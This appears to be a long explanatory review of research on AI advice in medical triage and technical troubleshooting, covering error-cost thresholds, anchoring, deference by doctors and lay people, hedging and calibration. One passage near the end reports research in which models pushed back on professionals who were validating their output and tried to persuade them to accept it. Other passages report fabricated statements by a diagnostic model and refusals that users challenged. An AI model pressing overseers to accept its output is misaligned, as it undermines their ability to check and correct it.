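3. They repeated this for 1,248 versions of the cases and found the probability at which the recommendations tended to switch to emergency care.
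4. They converted this threshold into a cost ratio with the formula for the action threshold, 1/(1 + R).

Suppose a model puts the chance of an emergency at 5%, 15%, 30%, 60% and 90% in five cases, and sends the last three patients to hospital. Its threshold lies between 15% and 30%. If it is 20%, R is 4, so the model acts as if missing an emergency were four times as bad as a needless trip. If the model sent only the last patient and its threshold were 75%, R would be one third, and the model would be acting as if a needless trip were three times as bad as a missed emergency. Real choices don't always switch at a single probability, so the researchers fitted a curve to find the threshold that best explained them.

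The choice of threshold has large consequences. The table compares ChatGPT Health's rates with those of two invented models, using a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 50 of whom have an emergency. One invented model has the lowest rates in the ranges above, and the other has the highest. Harm is measured in units of one needless visit.

| System | Missed emergencies | Needless emergency visits | Cost if R is 10 | Cost if R is 100 |
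|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health (48% caught, 10% false alarms) | 26 | 95 | 355 | 2,695 |
| Lowest rates (94% caught, 12% false alarms) | 3 | 114 | 144 | 414 |
| Highest rates (100% caught, 28% false alarms) | 0 | 266 | 266 | 266 |

The more cautious of the two invented models is better only if a missed emergency is more than about 51 times as bad as a needless visit. ChatGPT Health's rates are better than the less cautious model's only if a needless visit is worse than a missed emergency, which few people would accept. These comparisons assume that the rates from four written emergencies apply to everyone, so they are more useful for illustrating the reasoning than for predicting results.

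Yamin and colleagues then stated in the prompt, in ordinary language, how much more serious it was to miss a patient who needed emergency care than to send one who didn't (ten times as serious, for example). With a ratio of five or ten, GPT-5-mini caught roughly 50% more emergencies, with no increase in needless referrals. On a larger set that counted the borderline cases as emergencies, it caught roughly 30% more, with slightly more needless referrals.

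Other models also shifted in the intended direction, but by different amounts. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely, even with little reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 shifted less than the stated ratios required. GPT-5-mini hardly shifted at its lowest reasoning setting. Without a stated ratio, the models' thresholds varied widely, so someone who switches models may get a different balance of errors without knowing it.

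The researchers caution that the threshold does not fully explain ChatGPT Health's errors. At the same false alarm rate, triage based on GPT-5-mini's own probabilities would have caught more emergencies than the service did. A change of threshold that catches more emergencies should also produce more false alarms, yet stating a ratio raised the number caught without adding false alarms. The prompt may therefore have made the model's choices more consistent with its own estimates as well as more cautious. The researchers also could not reproduce the service itself, because OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions and safeguards and the audited version is no longer available.

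Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, which affects what a recovered ratio means. Suppose a model sends patients to hospital when it estimates the chance of an emergency at above 20%, but half of the patients given a 20% chance actually have one. The model's R is 4 based on its stated probabilities, but 1 based on what happens to patients. A hospital can avoid this by choosing the threshold that works best on cases its own doctors have reviewed. Someone at home with a sore calf has no such cases, but can still say how much they would mind a needless visit.

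The good ranking may also depend on the choice of cases. When the borderline cases counted as emergencies, the discrimination scores fell to between 0.88 and 0.94. Those scores are still good, but people most need advice about the borderline cases, which include suspected clots.

### Advice that comes before the question

In the triage test by Hua and colleagues, which included the long reply to a dizzy user, models received the patient's information in stages. Without special instructions, only 19.0% of replies asked for more information when that was the right step. Instructing the models to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. Even with that instruction, 42% of replies in these cases recommended a non-urgent visit to a doctor, which was the most common mistake.

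Such advice can end the conversation before the user mentions the symptom that matters, even though it sounds responsible. The models did better once they had all the information. In one part of the test, accuracy with the instruction was 58.4% across all stages and 73.9% at the final stage. Some of that gain may be only because asking was less often the right answer by then.

The instruction also changed which mistakes the models made. With it, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend a doctor in 5.5% of the cases that needed one, but recommended one in 56.9% of the cases that didn't yet need one. Gemini Pro failed to recommend a doctor in 63.7% of the cases that needed one and recommended one in 14.6% of those that didn't yet. Average accuracy would hide this difference, which matters to a user who wants to know whether the advice to see a doctor is more than habit.

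The researchers limited replies to 300 tokens, and about 14% of the uninstructed replies may have reached this limit. Some replies put their questions last, so the limit may have cut off some of those questions, and the 19.0% figure could be slightly too low.

Longer replies can be clearer than shorter ones. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) compared two triage tools, one of which added fixed rules to a prompted language model. The tool with rules wrote about 125 words per case, compared with 230 for the other, and its text scored as easier to read on a standard formula. Yet clinicians and two raters without medical training found the longer replies clearer. On 10,030 records of emergency patients, the tool with rules undertriaged 29.8%, compared with 13.1% for the other. Clinicians scored both tools lowest on whether they asked enough questions.

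More recent models still sometimes recommend less urgent care than patients need. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports this error, called undertriage, in 4.7% of ChatGPT-5.5's replies to patients' questions about breathing problems, 9.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 13.3% of Grok 4.1's. In the high-risk cases, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. Some increase in these cases is inevitable, because a model can't undertriage someone who needs no care. The high-risk rates come from only 50 replies per model, so the differences between models are uncertain.

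### Sticking to the first complaint

A good question is useful only if the answer can change the advice. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested this with conversations between nurses and emergency patients. They asked six models to rate each patient's urgency from 1 to 5 at five points, showing them more of the conversation each time. Language models generated 425 of the conversations from hospital records, and two clinicians wrote another 50.

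The researchers scored agreement with the correct ratings on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large errors count more than small ones. With a complete written record, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. They scored lower at every point in the conversations, and their scores did not reliably improve as they read more of a conversation.

The researchers removed different parts of the conversations to find out what the ratings depended on. Removing the first four turns, in which the patient states the main complaint, changed the models' accuracy at every later point. Removing later parts made almost no difference, even though they included vital signs and medical history.

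The models could pick out warning signs when asked, so they had not simply overlooked the later information. In the four models for which the researchers could read the probability assigned to the correct rating, it typically fell to between a half and a sixth of its starting value as the conversation went on. Longer reasoning before answering did not generally help.

Three emergency clinicians read 50 of the same conversations and chose when to give a rating. They tended to wait longer than the models, and each scored at least 0.887. Given the same choice, the best model scored 0.295.

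Anchoring of this kind would defeat the purpose of asking the traveller a discriminating question. If the traveller first says "I think I've pulled a muscle" and later mentions a swollen calf, the estimated chance of a clot should rise from 5% to about 27%. An anchored adviser would acknowledge the swelling but still advise rest. Prompting the model to reconsider every cause after each new fact is one precaution, though Srirag and colleagues found that several other ways of prompting did not solve the problem.

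This result doesn't necessarily contradict Hua and colleagues, who found better accuracy at the final stage. Their test put everything the patient had said into one message, while Srirag and colleagues used a dialogue in which the important facts were scattered among a nurse's questions. A model may handle a summary better than a conversation. If so, a chatbot could summarise the symptoms before giving its advice, which would also let the user correct mistakes.

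Other people's opinions can influence the advice too. In the ChatGPT Health audit, some versions of a case mentioned a friend who was either alarmed or thought it was nothing serious. In borderline cases, such remarks raised the share of recommendations that changed from 3.3% to 13.3%. Slightly more than half of the changes were towards less urgent care, and most stayed within the range that the doctors accepted.

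Missing information should make an adviser more careful, but it may have little effect. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When the patient supplied only a fifth of the relevant history, models identified 13.8% of cases as ones they could not yet decide, compared with 5.2% when the history was complete. They did not consider a wider range of causes. A patient who is not asked how quickly the pain peaked, and never mentions that it took only seconds, may therefore get a confident answer about tension headaches.

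Simulated patients are convenient for such tests but can mislead. In the British trial, Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard. Testing with simulated patients can show how a model handles missing facts, but it doesn't reliably show what people will leave out or misunderstand.

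### How users respond to answers in real conversations

Records of real conversations avoid the artificial setting. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message, on all kinds of subjects. Users had either shared the conversations publicly or agreed to have them collected. In about three-quarters of the pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation.

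Users questioned 28.7% of these answers. Some checked the answer, for instance by asking "Are you sure?" or requesting a source, and others said it was wrong. In the remaining cases, they carried on without visible doubt. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address.

Users tended to check and challenge answers more when the answers expressed uncertainty, with slightly more checking than challenging. This is encouraging for honest hedging, since a user who asks a follow-up question is still engaged with the problem. When people were looking for information, refusals were associated more with challenges than with checks, as one might expect if users found them unhelpful. These are only associations, however, and models may hedge more on difficult questions, where users would question the answers anyway.

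A language model sorted the users' messages into these categories. One person reviewed a sample and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many examples the model had missed. Biswas and Lin also note that users who carry on do not necessarily agree. A user may have looked the answer up elsewhere. Asking the same chatbot for confirmation is a weak check because the reply comes from the system that may have made the mistake.

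The most important omission for assessing dangers is conversations that ended with the AI's answer, because the researchers could study only answers to which the user replied. A traveller who read "You've strained your calf" and closed the app would be missing from the figures, whether they then rested at home or went straight to a doctor. Researchers would have to contact such people afterwards to find out what they did. The Fitbit study already sent some participants a message two weeks later to ask what diagnosis they had received. Also asking what they did after reading the AI's list would show whether it led people with real symptoms to seek the right care.

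## When the user is an expert

Lay people in the British trial picked the right condition from a model's suggestions only slightly more often than chance. A doctor reading the same conversation could judge which condition fitted the symptoms and what to check next. This suggests that an adviser can give experts more alternatives and less guidance, but experiments with professionals support this only in part, because experts still follow some wrong suggestions and ignore some right ones.

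### Doctors with and without AI

*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested AMIE, a Google model tuned for diagnosis, on 302 difficult published cases. For each case, two clinicians from a group of 20 each wrote a ranked list of possible diagnoses without help. One then revised their list with search engines and reference works, while the other could also question AMIE.

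Clinicians added the right diagnosis only when revising their lists in 73 cases with AMIE and 37 with search alone. But those with AMIE ranked it first in 25.2% of cases, barely more than the 24.3% for those with search. AMIE therefore helped them think of the right diagnosis more than it helped them choose it. That is still useful when a doctor can order a test to choose between the possibilities, which these written cases did not allow.

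A smaller trial from 2024 found almost no benefit from giving doctors a chatbot. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 doctors worked through up to six written cases with their usual resources, and half of them also had a chatbot. Graders scored their reasoning as well as their diagnoses.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 153 primary care doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs before and after seeing an AI system's suggestion. The researchers chose the images so that the AI would be correct on about 79% of them.

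| Measure | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues: right diagnosis in the top ten | 33.6% (44.4% with search) | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| McDuff and colleagues: right diagnosis first | 15.9% (24.3% with search) | 25.2% | 29.2% |
| Trial of 50 doctors: reasoning score | 74% | 76% (could be chance) | about 90% |
| Xu and colleagues: right skin diagnosis first | 11.5% | about 33% | about 79% |

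The AI alone did best in every row. The tests were unusual, since the published cases are diagnostic puzzles and the skin doctors could not examine or question patients. Even so, the doctors gained much less accuracy from the AI than they could have.

Later trials have not settled how much doctors gain. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, from September 2026, calls the evidence mixed and cites a second GPT-4 trial with a modest improvement. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a more encouraging trial in which general cardiologists used AMIE. The cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses, but they usually caught these and made fewer errors overall with its help. Most of these trials used models now well behind the best available. As models improve, doctors will more often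 be wrong when they override them.

### A ranked list compared with an explanation

Doctors learn to think in ranked lists of possible causes, so a list might suit them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. A control group had no AI, and the others saw one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4, with its errors left in.

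| What radiologists saw | How often the AI was right | Change in radiologists' accuracy | How often they followed a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

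The ranges in the last column depend on whether the AI's explanation was correct. For the list, the column counts only its first diagnosis.

The list had the worst first suggestions, which makes it harder to conclude that experts should get reasoning instead. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases when it wrote a list and in four when it reasoned step by step, so the last column compares behaviour on different cases. Spitzer and colleagues also looked only at cases in which all the formats were right or all were wrong. In those cases, radiologists scored 96% with the list, 94% with the reasoning and 78% without AI. But radiologists still did better with the reasoning when the researchers adjusted statistically for the AI's errors across all the cases.

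The experiment suggests that experts given a list won't necessarily consider every entry, though it doesn't show that lists are bad for them. Many of these radiologists seem to have taken the first item as the answer. Step-by-step reasoning may help because it ties the diagnosis to particular features of the scan, which a radiologist can look for. A list could do the same if each entry named the finding that would rule it out.

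### Written reasons and 48 proposals

Reasons can also persuade people without making them more accurate. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. 228 evaluators judged which of 48 proposals for improving health care deserved a full review. They made 3,002 decisions, some without AI, some with only GPT-4's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a written rationale of around 200 words.

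The table shows how often evaluators' decisions matched GPT-4's. They did not see its recommendation in the "No AI" column.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation alone | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion, such as having no prototype | 59% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Reject on a matter of judgement, such as overall quality | 24% | 44% | 56% |

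The rationale made a clear difference only on matters of judgement, where evaluators had no fact to look up and mostly disagreed with GPT-4 on their own.

The rationales did not improve the evaluators' choices. Since nobody could know yet which projects would succeed, the researchers measured quality by the opinions of outside judges. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, evaluators who saw only recommendations chose better proposals than those who also saw rationales or those who had no AI help. A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both kinds of AI help beat no help, but that rationales added no gain. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that the newest version returns to the less favourable result. Rationales led evaluators to reject more proposals that the expert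 panel would have advanced. The versions differ on whether advice with a rationale is better than no advice, but in all of them the rationale raised compliance without raising quality.

Wright calls all 228 evaluators experienced, but 156 were students. The other 72 were staff, reviewers or others connected with MIT Solve. The effects were mostly similar in the two groups, so familiarity with this kind of work gave little protection. Both groups had only two and a half minutes per proposal, which left little time to check a rationale against the application, so experts with more time might do better.

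### Why experts reject good advice and accept bad advice

The doctors in the 2024 trial may not have made full use of the chatbot's accuracy because people give outside advice too little weight. In an interview published by MIT, researchers describe an experiment in which people checking facts saw an AI's probability that each statement was true. When the AI was very confident, people did worse than it would have done alone, and they sometimes overrode it even when it gave a probability of 95%. Another possible explanation is that the doctors asked the chatbot less useful questions than the trial's researchers did when they tested it alone.

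Experts may also stop looking once they have a plausible answer, which doctors call premature closure. Giving the radiologists a list of alternatives did not clearly raise their accuracy, although it ought to counter premature closure. These trials also do not show how often doctors rejected the AI's suggestion because they already had their own idea.

Asking experts for their own view before showing them the AI's may also preserve their independence, but it has not been shown to produce better diagnoses. Xu and colleagues asked some doctors for a diagnosis before showing them the AI's, and showed others the AI's diagnosis immediately. They classed participants who were never right when the AI was wrong as deferential. Among doctors who saw written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's diagnosis came first. Final accuracy did not differ once everyone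 had seen the same information.

Wrong suggestions hardly changed the skin doctors' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resilience. But doctors who were right only 11.5% of the time unaided had little accuracy to lose, and a doctor who swapped one wrong diagnosis for another would get the same score. Medical students were more often deferential than doctors on the same images, but this is also weak evidence, because someone who knows less will be right less often when the AI is wrong, even if they ignore it.

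*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the ratings were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones, so experience considerably reduced the effect but did not prevent it.

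A fluent rationale may be especially hard to resist because people use wording to judge how much someone knows. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* notes that non-experts may have difficulty detecting a model's errors, citing work by Bower and colleagues on how experts and novices judge what others know. Novices and experts can both notice that a reply is specific and assured, but experts can also check whether the specific statements are true. In the MIT Solve experiment, a judgement about overall quality gave even the experts few statements to check.

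Experts can question a doubtful answer, but the model's reply is not always reliable. The cardiologists found that AMIE corrected its fabrications when they asked about them. But Harvard describes research in which professionals tried to validate models' output and the models pushed back, trying to persuade them to accept it. Experts do better to ask for something they can verify elsewhere, such as a test result or a line in a log.

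### A full list for experts and one answer for novices?

The evidence does not support either half of the advice, as usually stated, that designers should give experts the full list of possibilities and novices a single answer.

The clinicians with AMIE wrote better lists of diagnoses, but the radiologists gained little from a ranked list of five. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists from AI models improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Perhaps a list most helps people who can recognise the right diagnosis but would not have thought of it, since specialists may have thought of it already and lay people may not recognise it. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* looked for a similar difference between senior and less senior doctors, but had too few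 participants (42) to tell whether there was one.

Novices who are given a single answer may believe it even when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues also had 623 lay people decide whether photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The table shows how their accuracy changed after they saw the AI's answer.

| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The answer and the AI's confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
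| The answer and a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If both kinds of case matter equally, it helps on average unless the AI is wrong more than about 42% of the time. The AI here was wrong on two images in 12, so explanations raised overall accuracy. But a missed melanoma is much worse than a needless appointment, and average accuracy may not reflect that difference.

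In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead author Orson Xu says that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner." The explanations gave experts limited help. Doctors' accuracy rose by 17.7 points with written explanations and by 25.8 points with the prediction alone, a difference that could be due to chance. But their confidence matched their accuracy better with explanations than without AI (a correlation of 0.49 versus 0.08).

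The lay people and the doctors did different tasks, so their results are not directly comparable. The experiment with MIT Solve gave experts and students the same task, but it compared recommendations with and without reasons, not one answer with several. None of these studies gave lay people and experts the same problem and varied whether they saw a single answer or a ranked list, so the advice to tailor the number of alternatives to the user's expertise rests on comparing separate experiments.

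### An engineer and a shop owner with the same error

Suppose an online shop's database fails to answer a few requests each day, and the error message shows only a timeout. The engineer who runs the database asks an AI system about it, and so does the owner of another shop with the same problem. The engineer and the owner may differ more in what they can do about an answer than in how many possible causes they can follow.

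In this invented example, there is an 80% chance that too many requests arrive at busy times and a 17% chance of another harmless fault, such as a slow query. There is also a 3% chance that a failing disk has damaged some of the stored orders and the nightly backups have been copying the damage. If nobody notices before the disk dies, rebuilding the records will take 80 hours, or 4,800 minutes.

The engineer can load last night's backup onto a spare machine and check it in 30 minutes. If the check always finds the damage in time, it is worth doing when the chance of damage is above 30/4,800, or about 0.6%. The owner would have to hire someone, which would cost as much as 240 minutes of the owner's own work, so the owner's threshold is 5%. A 3% chance of damage therefore justifies an immediate check for the engineer but not for the owner.

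Asking whether the timeouts also occur at quiet times can help the owner decide whether to hire someone. Suppose they do in 80% of cases with a failing disk, but in only 20% of other cases. If the answer is yes, the chance of damage rises to 11% and the owner should hire someone. If the answer is no, the chance falls to 0.8% and the owner can wait. The engineer should check the backup either way.

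Here is how the system might answer each of them.

- To the engineer: "Most likely you're running out of connections at peak load (about 80%). A slow query or lock contention could also do it. Rule out a failing disk (about 3%), because the damage could already be in your backups. Suspend backup deletion, restore last night's copy to a spare machine and run a consistency check. Timeouts at low traffic would count against the connection theory."
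- To the owner: "Your database is probably getting more requests than it can handle at busy times, which doesn't harm your data. There is a small chance, about 3 in 100, that a disk is failing and has spoilt your backups too. Ask your hosting company today to stop deleting old backups. Do the errors also happen when the shop is quiet? If so, pay someone to test the backups now."

Each reply names a most likely explanation, mentions the danger and protects the old backups, one of which may be the last good copy. The engineer's reply lists more causes than the owner's and includes a finding that would overturn that explanation. Leaving out the failing disk would be equally serious in either reply.

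### Working out who is asking

A system can guess at expertise from a user's vocabulary, the steps they have already tried, and whether they ask what an error means or how to isolate it. All of these clues can mislead. The owner may paste in a technical log that the hosting company sent, and the engineer may type "db keeps timing out, help". Expertise is also narrow, so the same engineer is a lay person when asking about a sore calf. As with numeracy, a job title is only a rough guide to what one person will understand.

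Asking "Can you restore a backup yourself?" is better than asking "Are you an expert?" because the answer is directly relevant to the advice, and people can give it without rating their own ability.

Guessing wrongly hurts the owner more than the engineer. An owner who receives the engineer's reply may not know how to carry out any of it and may do nothing. On the invented figures, the question about quiet times would lead 22% of such owners to hire someone. This would take an average of 52 minutes per owner, counting those who hire no one, and prevent an average loss of 115 minutes. The plain version therefore saves an average of about 63 minutes per owner. If an engineer takes 20 seconds to read it, it is worth including whenever more than about one in 190 people asking resembles the owner.

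However, giving the engineer only the plain version could waste more than 20 seconds. The engineer may know that the connection limit is far above the shop's traffic, and could correct the system's main theory if the reply mentioned connections. A sensible default is to begin with the plain answer and the urgent step, then offer the technical detail. Putting everything into one long reply is riskier for the owner, since people in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues had more confidence in longer explanations but were no better at spotting wrong ones.

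Xu and colleagues suggest that systems adapt to how readily each user defers to the AI, as well as to the user's expertise. In their experiment, lay people who readily deferred were right 66% of the time before seeing the AI's answer, compared with 73% for the rest. Users who accept every suggestion without comment may therefore be the ones who most need a prompt to check something themselves, though they would be hard for a system to distinguish from experts who simply agree.

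## How well models' words match what they know

The engineer and the shop owner both had to rely on the system's figure of 3% for a failing disk. That figure is useful only if the disk turns out to be failing in about 3% of similar cases. Developers have described how they want models to express doubt, and researchers have measured how closely models' words and percentages match the facts.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

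OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under its rule of thumb, a model should express uncertainty whenever this would, or should, influence what the user does. It should be more explicit when it is less sure or when a mistake would do more harm. This is close to the earlier conclusion that a danger is worth mentioning if doing so changes what people do, watch for or ask next.

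OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. When it is uncertain whether an answer is right, the best choice also depends on how far apart these outcomes are in value. Suppose they are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the answer has probability q of being right. A confident answer scores 4q points on average, and a hedged one scores 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. The model should then answer confidently when q is above 50% and decline to answer when it is below 50%, so hedging never has an advantage. If a confident wrong answer scores −4 instead, hedging is best when q is between 50% and 83%. Both scales fit OpenAI's ranking, so the ranking alone doesn't determine how much doubt justifies a hedge.

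The examples in the document also treat needless doubt as a fault. If a user asks why one company wants to buy another, replying only that the reason is hard to know is a violation. The model should give the likely reasons and add that neither company has confirmed them. If a photo of a pill bottle is too blurry to read, the model should ask for the drug's name, since guessing and replying "I can't answer that" are both violations. The model should usually attempt an answer and tell the user what information would improve it. It should also briefly volunteer a concern when the conversation seems to be going against the user's long-term goals.

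By default, OpenAI wants models to use phrases such as "I think" and to avoid percentages unless a user asks for them. This fits poorly with research on risk communication, which found that readers understood probability words much better with a numerical range beside them. The ranked answer about the calf, which includes "one in twenty", would arguably break this default. Users can ask for numbers, but many won't realise that the model uses "unlikely" to mean something different from what they take it to mean.

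According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed guidance meant for older models, so some of the October wording may have changed.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully meet these aims. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested several of these models on 596 prompts and used another model to grade the responses. Overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. They give no separate figure for expressing uncertainty, and they tested 225 points with an average of fewer than three prompts each.

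### Calibration error and the Brier score

The measure of calibration that Steyvers and colleagues used is called the expected calibration error. Its formula is:

calibration error = Σ (n / N) × |share right − average confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a group with similar confidence, N is the total number of answers, and Σ means adding up the results for all the groups. The Brier score doesn't need groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

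Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (confidence − result)²

Lower is better for both. In this invented example, three models answer the same five questions and get the same three right, but state different levels of confidence.

| | Result | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Right | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Question 2 | Wrong | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Question 3 | Right | 60% | 60% | 80% |
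| Question 4 | Right | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Question 5 | Wrong | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Calibration error | | 0.20 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Discrimination | | 0.42 | 0.50 | 1 |

Model A gave two answers with 90% confidence and got one right, a 40-point gap between confidence and accuracy. It gave three with 60% confidence and got two right, a gap of about 7 points. Its calibration error is therefore 2/5 of 0.40 plus 3/5 of 0.067, or 0.20. The squared differences between its confidence and each outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) are 0.01, 0.81, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.36, which average 0.30.

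Model B always gives 60% and is right 60% of the time, so its calibration is perfect. But like the adviser who told every traveller 85%, it doesn't show which answers are wrong. Model C has the worst calibration error because it is underconfident when right and overconfident when wrong, yet a user can easily see which two answers to doubt. Its discrimination score is perfect, while Model B's is no better than guessing. Model C has the better Brier score because that score depends on both calibration and discrimination.

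The calibration error also depends on how researchers group the answers. If we put all five of Model A's answers in one group, its average confidence is 72% and its accuracy is 60%, so the error falls from 0.20 to 0.12. The Brier score doesn't depend on grouping. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting its true belief. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.24 if it gives 60% and 0.33 if it gives 90%. This property makes the score useful as a reward in training.

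### How a hedge becomes a number

Neither formula can score a hedge like "I'd say it's a strain, but I wouldn't swear to it" until someone turns it into a number. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) does this in seven languages.

1. They had GPT-5 mini write answers to factual questions with different degrees of confidence, and picked 80 answers in each language.
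2. They asked ten native speakers of each language to judge, from the wording alone, the lowest and highest chance of being right that the AI seemed to give its answer.
3. They fitted a curve to the readers' ranges for each answer, to show which probabilities the wording suggested most strongly.
4. For a new hedge, they had a program find the most similar phrases in the collection and average their values. When they tested the program on phrases that readers had already rated, its estimates were off by about 7.5 percentage points on average.

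Readers' ranges averaged 22 to 29 points wide, depending on the language. For 11% of the phrases, the ranges fell into two separate clusters. In English, this was usually because one person disagreed with everyone else, but readers were more evenly divided over "I guess d." Some Japanese phrases contained two hedges, which some readers took as almost no confidence and others as moderate doubt. The researchers excluded people who rated very confident phrases too low or very doubtful ones too high. This should have removed careless readers, but may also have hidden some real disagreement.

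Ratings also varied by language. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher probabilities to the most doubtful phrases, and Japanese speakers gave lower probabilities to the most confident ones. However, GPT-5 mini wrote the phrases separately in each language, so the phrases themselves may have differed in strength.

These disagreements limit what a calibration score for hedges can mean. Suppose a model puts "probably" in ten answers and seven are right. It is calibrated for a reader who takes "probably" to mean 70%, overconfident for one who takes it to mean 85%, and underconfident for one who takes it to mean 55%. The score describes the model's calibration for an average reader, who may interpret "probably" differently from the person asking.

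### Choosing words for known probabilities

When a model uses the wrong word for a probability, it may have misjudged the probability or described it badly. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested only the description, by giving nine models the numbers to describe. Each prompt contained 100 simulated estimates of one probability, such as the chance of a flood or a severe allergic reaction. The model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the estimate was.

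The researchers repeated each prompt ten times to measure consistency, which is how often a model chose the same phrase for the same numbers. Their calibration score, unlike the calibration error above, measures whether a model uses stronger phrases for higher numbers. A perfect score is 1, and a model loses points if it never uses some of the phrases. The table shows five of the nine models, and the other four had calibration scores between the highest and lowest shown.

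| Model | Calibration: likelihood | Calibration: certainty of the estimate | Consistency: likelihood | Consistency: certainty of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

Gemma usually chose the same phrase for the same numbers, but its phrases were a poor guide to how likely the event was. A user who asked it twice would probably get the same phrase, and might wrongly take this as a sign of accuracy. GPT-5.4 was much more accurate: its phrases were off by 8 percentage points on average from the meanings experts give them, while most of the other models were off by 24 to 41. All nine models tended to overstate how likely the event was, though GPT-5.4 did so by only about 1 point.

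Six of the nine models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so their failures are weak evidence about the leading chatbots. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, is a better guide. Its score suggests that a leading model can already choose a suitable word for a 5% risk if it has the right number.

All nine models were bad at describing how certain the estimate was. They mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", regardless of the numbers. Giving them summary figures instead of the 100 estimates did not help, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble with the wording rather than the statistics.

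The test may exaggerate this weakness, because even its least certain estimates were fairly precise. For a risk of about 45%, nearly all the estimates lay between 32% and 59% in the least certain case, and between 42% and 48% in the most certain. A sensible adviser might never call either case "completely uncertain", but would lose points for not using the phrase. The instructions also asked about the uncertainty of "the event", which could mean chance rather than doubt about the estimate. When the researchers scored the answers by how widely the estimates were spread, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

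### Internal, stated and perceived confidence

A chatbot user rarely supplies the probability, so the model has to judge for itself how likely it is to be right. Terranova and colleagues compared several signs of that judgement in 23 versions of open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions with four options, and the researchers measured confidence in four ways:

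- the probability that the model assigned to the letter of its answer
- how often it gave the same answer in ten attempts
- a hedge, which the researchers turned into a number
- a percentage that the model stated.

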